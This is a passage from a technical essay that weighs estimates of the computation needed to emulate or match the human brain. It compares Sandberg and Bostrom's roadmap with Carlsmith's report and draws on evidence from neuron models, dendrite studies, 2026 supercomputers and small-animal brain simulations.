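a thousand times the printed value and in line with the recalculated level 5. The memory figure beside it is wrong too. Fourteen bytes in each of 10^15 compartments make 1.12 × 10^17 bits, and the appendix has 1.12 × 10^28, as if someone had multiplied by the number of neurons twice.

These errors matter less for the roadmap's forecast than for anyone who reuses its totals. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed exponential growth in computing, so a tenfold error moves a date by only about five years, which is why they said exact numbers were unnecessary. The assumed price does affect the earlier dates. Their supercomputer formula starts from Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million in 2008 and ran at 10^15 FLOP/s, and assumes that performance per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years. It gives 10^22 FLOP/s in 2033 for $100 million, but in 2041 for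 the $1 million in the column heading. If the total is also corrected to 10^21, a $1 million machine arrives in about 2038 on the supercomputer trend and 2062 on the trend for ordinary computers. With or without these corrections, their broad conclusion that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough depends on the faster supercomputer trend.

### Carlsmith's budget

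Carlsmith built his main estimate by adding up the signalling that a model of the brain would have to reproduce. He reasoned that a process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest. The estimate counts synapses, firing decisions (whether a neuron's inputs make it spike) and learning separately.

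Carlsmith multiplied 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second. The firing rate is low because spikes use a lot of energy. He cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The low estimate assumes one FLOP per arrival, which adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. The high estimate assumes 100, more than enough to follow the rise and decay of the synapse's conductance. Simulating the synapses would then take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

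Compute estimates for firing decisions cover the same range. One operation per neuron every 10 ms, as in the simplest artificial neural networks, comes to 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Izhikevich's model comes to about 10^15 FLOP/s and the single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model to about 10^17. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is "overkill" for the brain's tasks and uses its figure as his high-end estimate. He also lists a deep network trained to imitate one cortical neuron, which would require about 10^21 FLOP/s when scaled to the whole brain, but he gives that result little weight.

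Carlsmith allows from below 10^13 up to 10^17 FLOP/s for learning and expects other kinds of signalling to add little. His overall range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The close match between the entries is not independent confirmation, because he started from one FLOP per spike arrival and added a margin of up to a hundredfold. He says the low and high values are neither principled nor fully independent.

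Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10%. The second judgement draws partly on physics. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least 0.69kT of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts could pay for at most

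20 / (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second.

If each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP is enough to reproduce it, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is an upper limit. Carlsmith doesn't consider this conclusive, since both conditions are assumptions. He finds it more persuasive that the brain's parts use far more energy than the minimum needed to erase a bit. For example, a single cortical spike releases 10^10 to 10^11 kT.

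The roadmap's printed 10^22 is above this ceiling. The two figures are compatible because simulating a mechanism can take many more operations than the mechanism usefully performs. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100, a graphics processor that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP for each of its 2 × 10^10 transistors at each of its 10^9 clock ticks per second. That makes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 200,000 times what the chip can do. A count of ion channels and compartments could overestimate the brain's useful computation in the same way. An emulator that reproduced the dynamics at that level would still have to perform the extra operations.

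### Counting time steps or counting spikes

Carlsmith's estimate is partly clock-driven and partly event-driven. He counts computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives, but for a neuron's firing decision at every time step. Although synapses outnumber neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 times, firing decisions still matter in his total because a neuron goes through 1,000 or more time steps per second and fires at most about once.

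If a simulation updates every synapse each millisecond, at one FLOP per update, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Counting operations only when spikes arrive reduces this to 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Most of the gap between the roadmap's level 4 estimate and Carlsmith's low-end figures comes from this difference in counting rather than from disagreement about neurons.

Counting firing decisions by the spike lowers the Hodgkin–Huxley figure as well. As Carlsmith reads him, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 1,200 operations, the cost of one simulated millisecond, for each spike a neuron fires. At one spike per second the brain then needs

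10^11 neurons × 1 spike per second × 1,200 FLOP = 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s,

a thousandth of the clock-driven figure. But this pays for one millisecond of membrane activity in every thousand. The inputs that arrive during the other 999 ms determine whether the neuron fires, and a program that solves the Hodgkin–Huxley equations can't skip over them. So 10^14 is a budget for some cheaper rule that predicts the spikes, if there is one. The computer scientist Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a model could collect a neuron's inputs over a stretch of time and then work out all its spikes for that stretch at once.

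Updating a neuron only when an input arrives doesn't help either, because 10,000 synapses at one spike per second deliver an input every 0.1 ms on average. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that clock-driven and event-driven simulations are about equally fast at such rates.

### What separates 10^17 from 10^21

With the units corrected, the two reports agree on the cost of a Hodgkin–Huxley compartment. They differ in how many compartments a neuron has.

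| Estimate | Compartments per neuron | FLOP/s per compartment | Total for 10^11 neurons, FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,200 operations per spike, one spike per second | 1 | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10^14 |
| Carlsmith, single compartment | 1 | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| Six compartments, as in the 2006 Blue Gene network | 6 | 1.2 × 10^6 | 7.2 × 10^17 |
| Roadmap appendix, recalculated | 10^4 | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
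| Roadmap level 5, as printed | 10^4 | 10^7 | 10^22 |

The factor of 10,000 between Carlsmith's figure and the recalculated appendix comes entirely from the number of compartments. That number is the least certain input because it rests on a rule of thumb of one compartment per synapse. With 100 compartments per neuron, the total would be 1.2 × 10^19.

The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku provides a rough check on the recalculated appendix figure. Its estimated 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP per neuron per simulated second scales to 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons, about twice the appendix figure. The Fugaku estimate includes synapses and software overheads, so the agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that 10^21 FLOP/s is the right order of magnitude for a brain of many-compartment neurons.

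### From running a model to training one

Carlsmith wrote his report for a forecasting project, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra drew on it in her 2020 "biological anchors" forecast of when AI might transform the economy. Carlsmith's estimate is relevant to the forecast because developers train an AI system by running it many times, so a system that takes more computation to run generally takes more to train. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image and took about 10^19 to train.

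The simplest of Cotra's anchors multiplies the brain's computation per second by the time a person takes to grow up. At 10^15 FLOP/s over about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, the total is 10^24 FLOP. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives totals from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, and the many-compartment figure of 10^21 FLOP/s gives 10^30 FLOP. Cotra's other anchors add assumptions about how much data a system needs, or about evolution, which also have a large effect. In 2022 she moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040.

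### The largest machines of 2026

The fastest computer in the November 2026 TOP500 ranking is LineShine, at 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That speed is for Linpack, a benchmark that solves large systems of equations with 64-bit (double-precision) numbers. LineShine's speed is 18 times Carlsmith's Hodgkin–Huxley figure, but only about 1/550 of the recalculated many-compartment figure and about 1/4,500 of the printed 10^22.

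On a second benchmark, which depends much more on fetching data from memory, LineShine reached only 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, less than a fifth of what simulating the single-compartment brain requires. Solving membrane equations should run faster than this, because it involves a lot of arithmetic on a few stored values. Simulating synapses is more like the second benchmark, and the human-scale spiking simulation on LineShine sustained a similar 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

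Supercomputers have also improved more slowly than the roadmap's optimistic trend. Its formula predicts 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s for a $100 million machine in 2026, which is 34 times LineShine's speed. From Roadrunner to LineShine, the top speed rose tenfold about every 5.5 years. At that pace, the fastest machine, regardless of its price, would reach 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s in the early 2040s and 10^22 around 2047.

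AI data centres have much more capacity, at lower precision. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's installed AI computing power equals more than 15 million Nvidia H100 processors. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 15 million of them could reach roughly 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s if they all ran at full speed at once.

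Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough for adding up synaptic inputs, so low-precision hardware suits his lower compute estimates. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations are harder to run at low precision. In the standard 16-bit format, representable voltages near −65 mV are 1/16 mV apart. A voltage drifting by 1 mV per millisecond changes by only 0.01 mV in a 0.01 ms time step, so the computer would round away each change and the neuron would never reach its threshold. A program can avoid this by keeping the voltage and gating variables in 32-bit numbers, but it then loses some of the speed of low-precision hardware.

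## How much neuron detail is needed: evidence from recordings, simulations and expert judgement

Whether the Hodgkin–Huxley equations are too detailed or not detailed enough depends on the purpose of the simulation. A neuron model is good enough to match a brain's abilities if some network built from it can do the same tasks. If the goal is to reproduce a particular brain, the model has to respond as that brain's own neurons do, even in ways that don't affect any skill. Sandberg and Bostrom call such a copy an individual brain emulation and require its activity to be closer to the original brain's than to any other brain's.

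Even an individual emulation doesn't have to match the original spike for spike. As few as three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny differences growing until two runs diverge, and real neurons are noisy. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model's errors are tolerable if they are smaller than the brain's own noise. They still think it prudent to assume that an emulation has to resolve time to about a millisecond or finer, because some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons fires first, with a precision of under 5 ms.

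### Predicting the spikes of living neurons

One way to test a neuron model is to give it the same input as a living neuron and compare the spikes. *How good are neuron models* (Gerstner and Naud, 2009) describes an international competition that did this. Experimenters repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type of neuron in the cortex, and into an interneuron. Entrants tuned their models on the first 38 seconds of the recordings and then predicted the spikes in the next 22 seconds. The winner, an integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold, predicted 59.6% of the pyramidal cell's spikes and 81.6% of the interneuron's.

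No model could have scored 100% in the 2009 competition, because a neuron doesn't respond identically each time it receives the same current. Gerstner and Naud concluded that, for injected currents, threshold models that allow for neuronal fatigue predict all the predictable spikes. Earlier, in *Predicting spike timing of neocortical pyramidal neurons by simple threshold models*, Gerstner and Jolivet predicted up to 75% of spike times to within 2 ms in 24 rat neurons. But nobody entered a detailed model in the competition, possibly because such models are too hard to tune, so its results don't show that simple models beat detailed ones.

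Most of these experiments used brain slices and injected the current into the cell body. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) points out that this bypasses the synapses on the dendrites. The competition had two harder tasks. In one, a second electrode injected current into a dendrite 600 to 700 micrometres from the cell body, and the best entry was a threshold model with two extra equations for the dendrite. The other used a neuron in a living animal's lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. A threshold model given the neuron's input from the retina predicted 90.5% of its spikes. A relay neuron that follows a few strong inputs is probably easier to predict than a cortical neuron with thousands of weak ones.

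A good fit may also fail to carry over to new conditions. *Enhanced Sensitivity to Rapid Input Fluctuations by Nonlinear Threshold Dynamics* tested threshold models on six neurons, scoring how closely the predicted spike trains resembled the real ones. A standard version scored 0.76 on new data, but only 0.49 when fitted to a different set of currents. A version with a more flexible threshold scored 0.83 and 0.75 on the same two tests. This matters a lot for an emulation, whose neurons would receive inputs not used for fitting. Unlike Hodgkin–Huxley models, threshold models also can't predict the effects of temperature or of drugs that act on ion channels.

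### Do cortical spikes start too sharply?

A more basic doubt is whether the 1952 equations suit the cortex. Naundorf, Wolf and Volgushev (2006), in *Unique features of action potential initiation in cortical neurons*, recorded spikes from 47 neurons in the visual cortex of living cats and from slices of cat, rat and mouse brain. At the start of a spike, the rate of voltage rise increased from less than 5 mV/ms to more than 20 mV/ms within 0.2 ms, whereas the same increase took about 1 ms in a Hodgkin–Huxley-type model of a cortical neuron. The voltage at which spikes began also varied by up to 10 mV within a recording, compared with less than 2 mV in the model.

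Tuning the Hodgkin–Huxley model couldn't reproduce both the sharp start of spikes and the variation in their starting voltage. Making the sodium channels respond more steeply to voltage sharpened the start but reduced the variation. Naundorf and colleagues therefore proposed that sodium channels cooperate, with each opening making its neighbours more likely to open. This would violate the assumption, built into m³h, that gates open independently. To test the idea, they blocked some of the sodium channels with the poison tetrodotoxin. Spikes then started more gradually, as the cooperative model predicts. In a Hodgkin–Huxley model, removing channels changes a spike's height and starting voltage but not the sharpness of its start.

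David McCormick, Yousheng Shu and Yuguo Yu replied in 2007 that ordinary Hodgkin–Huxley channels are enough if the model includes the neuron's shape. Cortical spikes begin in the axon, 20 to 40 micrometres from the cell body, and travel back to it. The front of the spike steepens on the way, so an electrode in the cell body records a sudden start that is absent where the spike begins. *What Is the Most Realistic Single-Compartment Model of Spike Initiation?* (Brette, 2015) cites simultaneous recordings that support this. Spikes started smoothly at the cut end of the axon but suddenly in the cell body.

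Brette doesn't think this fully explains the data, because cortical neurons also respond to input as if they had a sharp threshold. They can follow signals of several hundred cycles per second, roughly ten times faster than a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model should allow. One explanation is that the sodium channels in the thin axon open almost together once the cell body reaches a critical voltage. Whether sodium channels cooperate is still unresolved. *Voltage sensors of a Na+ channel dissociate from the pore domain*, published in 2023, described the idea as controversial, and a 2026 model in *The impact of dynamic reversal potential* includes a fraction of cooperative channels.

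For cortical neurons, a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model may be a poor choice on both accuracy and computation. Brette concludes that integrate-and-fire models predict the spikes better, with a small fraction of the computation. Izhikevich's model predicts spikes poorly, although it reproduces all 20 firing behaviours on his list. The Hodgkin–Huxley model could be repaired without much extra computation. A separate compartment for the start of the axon would roughly double the arithmetic, and cooperative channels would change the sodium formula without adding many operations. Neither repair requires anything like 10,000 compartments, and the case for using thousands is based on the dendrites.

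### Dendrites, and networks trained to imitate a neuron

Dendrites combine their inputs nonlinearly. Many excitatory synapses have NMDA receptors, channels that open fully only when a chemical signal arrives while the local voltage is already raised. Synapses that are active close together therefore reinforce one another and can set off a local spike in one branch. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a model human neuron could produce about 25 independent, simultaneous spikes of this kind, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. Some human dendrites also produce a calcium spike in response to either of two inputs but not to both together, which a unit that only sums its inputs and applies a threshold can't do.

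One way to measure how much these effects matter is to train an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed neuron model. In 2003, as *Dendrites and Efficiency* recounts, Poirazi and Mel found that a two-layer network could predict a pyramidal cell's average firing rate. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried the harder task of predicting individual spikes to the millisecond. To imitate a multi-compartment model of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell, with synapses all over its dendrites, they needed a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. One hidden layer was enough when they removed the NMDA currents from the model, and a single hidden unit was enough to imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron.

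The network reproduced 94.6% of the variance in the voltage at the cell body. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it rated the first as more likely to contain a spike 99.1% of the time. Even with this score, the network could predict many false spikes, because most milliseconds contain no spike. If it wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2% of those silent milliseconds, it would add about two false spikes per second, which is more than many cortical neurons fire.

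*Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* counts 9.2 million trainable parameters in the seven-layer network. Using each one once per millisecond, for a multiplication and an addition, comes to

9.2 × 10^6 × 2 × 1,000 ≈ 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron,

or about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The same budget would pay for more than 16,000 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments per neuron. The network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model it imitated, but that probably reflects how well neural networks suit modern processors rather than a saving in arithmetic.

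The figure is an upper bound on the computation needed to imitate this model neuron. The experiment showed that a network of that size is enough, but a smaller one might be too, since accuracy had almost levelled off at four layers. The bound is also a poor guide to the whole brain, because about four in five human neurons are granule cells of the cerebellum, which have only a few short dendrites. Even a pyramidal cell may not use everything its dendrites can do. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the research centre where Beniaguev and colleagues worked, leaves open which of these capabilities the brain uses. On the other hand, the network was imitating a model with no learning, so a living neuron could do things that the network never had to reproduce.

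Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, showed how loose the bound was by fitting a different kind of network to the same data. Their network keeps a set of slowly fading memory values and updates them at each step, much as a neuron's voltage and ion concentrations carry over from one moment to the next. The general version reached the same accuracy in predicting spikes with 53,000 parameters. A version that first summed neighbouring synapses, as a dendritic branch might, needed about 8,000.

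| Network fitted to the detailed neuron | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beniaguev and colleagues | 9.2 million | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Spieler and colleagues, general version | 53,000 | 1 × 10^8 | 1 × 10^19 |
| Spieler and colleagues, with branches | 8,000 | 1.6 × 10^7 | 1.6 × 10^18 |

The last two rows use the same rough rule of two operations per parameter per millisecond. They leave out the computation needed to track each synapse's fading input, which adds a few million FLOP/s per neuron. The smallest network would still need 13 times as much computation as a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neuron. It also needed between 10 and 20 memory values, several times more than most simple neuron models have, and its accuracy fell sharply without nonlinear mixing of the inputs. So dendrites seem to add something that a simple single-compartment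 model lacks, but reproducing their effect on spikes may take a thousandth of the computation that the first attempt suggested.

### Many settings, one rhythm

Some of the best circuit-level evidence comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Single-compartment conductance-based models can reproduce its pyloric rhythm, a repeating sequence in which groups of neurons fire in turn. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated over 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit, varying the cells' conductances and synaptic strengths. About 450,000 versions produced a rhythm within the range the researchers had measured in living animals, and some of these had very different parameter values.

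Many settings will do for a modeller who only wants the rhythm, but this also means that a particular animal's settings can't be worked out from its rhythm alone. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that, for larger brains too, recordings of activity alone often can't fix a model's parameters. Electron microscopy, the standard way to map a brain's wiring, reveals little about which ion channels a membrane contains. Modellers can't safely fill the gaps with averages, since averaging the conductances of several working models can produce one that behaves like none of them, as Marder and others showed in 2002. A scan for an individual emulation would therefore have to measure the channels in each cell, or markers that predict them reliably.

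Marder cautions that a model may reproduce a circuit's steady rhythm and still lack the detail to reproduce its transitions between modes of activity. Her laboratory has found that crab circuits with similar rhythms at normal temperatures break down in different ways when they get too warm. Two models that produce the same rhythm could likewise differ in ways that show up only when conditions change.

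### Whole-brain models of flies and worms

Researchers can test simple neuron models using complete wiring diagrams of small animals' brains. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built an integrate-and-fire model of the adult fruit fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. All the neurons had the same membrane properties. The number of synapses set the strength of each connection, and the neurotransmitter determined whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. When the team activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. It also identified the circuit flies use to groom their antennae.

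Another 2024 model, by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, covered 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system. Each model neuron had a single voltage and produced no spikes. The team took the wiring from the real fly and trained the remaining parameters so that the network could detect motion. The trained network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. In both models the wiring evidently carries much of the information, at least about which neurons take part in a behaviour and what they respond to. Neither study tested learning or the millisecond timing that an emulation may need.

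The worm *C. elegans* has been modelled in more detail. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model from a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, simulates 136 of the worm's 302 neurons with many compartments and Hodgkin–Huxley-type channels. The worm has no voltage-gated sodium channels, so the squid's sodium equation doesn't apply, and the modellers used other channels tuned to recordings from worm neurons. The simulated worm zigzags toward food as a living one does. This reproduces known behaviour rather than predicting something new, and it doesn't show that simpler neurons would have failed.

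As a more decisive test, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed simulating the same system at several levels of detail to find out how much detail can be removed before its behaviour changes. Zanichelli and colleagues still call the necessary level of detail a central, unresolved question. They recommend answering it first in worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, with measurements of wiring, molecules and activity from the same individuals. In May 2026 the Allen Institute described the existing models of nearly all worm and fly neurons as basic, and reported estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of the zebrafish larva and the fly.

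### What experts think

Because there is so little direct evidence, the published estimates rely on judgement. Sandberg and Bostrom took an informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop, and the consensus was that emulation would need a level of detail between 4 (spiking networks) and 6 (cell chemistry). Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might have to include protein complexes, though mature ones could run at level 4 or 5. John Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain, while others put that minimum at level 5.

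The main argument for level 6 is that the Hodgkin–Huxley equations leave out important chemistry. About 200 chemical species help change the strength of synapses, and hormones and other signalling molecules can switch a network between firing patterns. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that an emulation whose synapses never changed would be like a severely confused person who can't form new memories. But they also think much of the chemistry may be redundant, so a handful of variables per synapse might be enough.

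Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts in 2020, mainly about matching the brain's abilities rather than emulating it, and they disagreed too. Some found his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. Others were more sceptical, including Erik De Schutter, who models Purkinje cells in detail. He told Carlsmith that neuroscientists can't yet put any limit on the biological detail that might matter, and that many common simplifications are based more on habit than on evidence.

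Neither group was a representative sample. The roadmap names only 13 workshop participants besides its authors, and people who thought emulation hopeless had little reason to attend. Carlsmith acknowledges that his choice of experts probably favoured those sympathetic to lower figures, since he found some through other interviewees and his own professional circles. Sandberg and the economist Robin Hanson were in both groups.

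Carlsmith's view that the Hodgkin–Huxley model is "overkill" is reasonable as a claim about abilities, because neurons mostly receive spikes from other neurons, and simple models predict many of those spikes. Artificial neural networks also support his view. Their units only sum weighted inputs and apply a simple function, yet the networks can do many things that people do, so useful abilities don't require ion channels. One such unit may still be unable to replace one neuron, because an artificial network may use hundreds of units to do what a single pyramidal cell does. The networks' success is also almost no evidence about how much detail emulation needs. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, told the Allen Institute that language models replicate some human behaviour without using the brain's architecture.

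Chris Eliasmith, another of Carlsmith's interviewees, has tested both sides of this distinction in his group's model, Spaun, which recognises digits, counts and remembers lists using integrate-and-fire neurons. In 2016 the group replaced some of these with detailed conductance-based neurons, and Spaun did the tasks about as well as before. With the detailed neurons, the group could also simulate how a dose of tetrodotoxin changed Spaun's performance.
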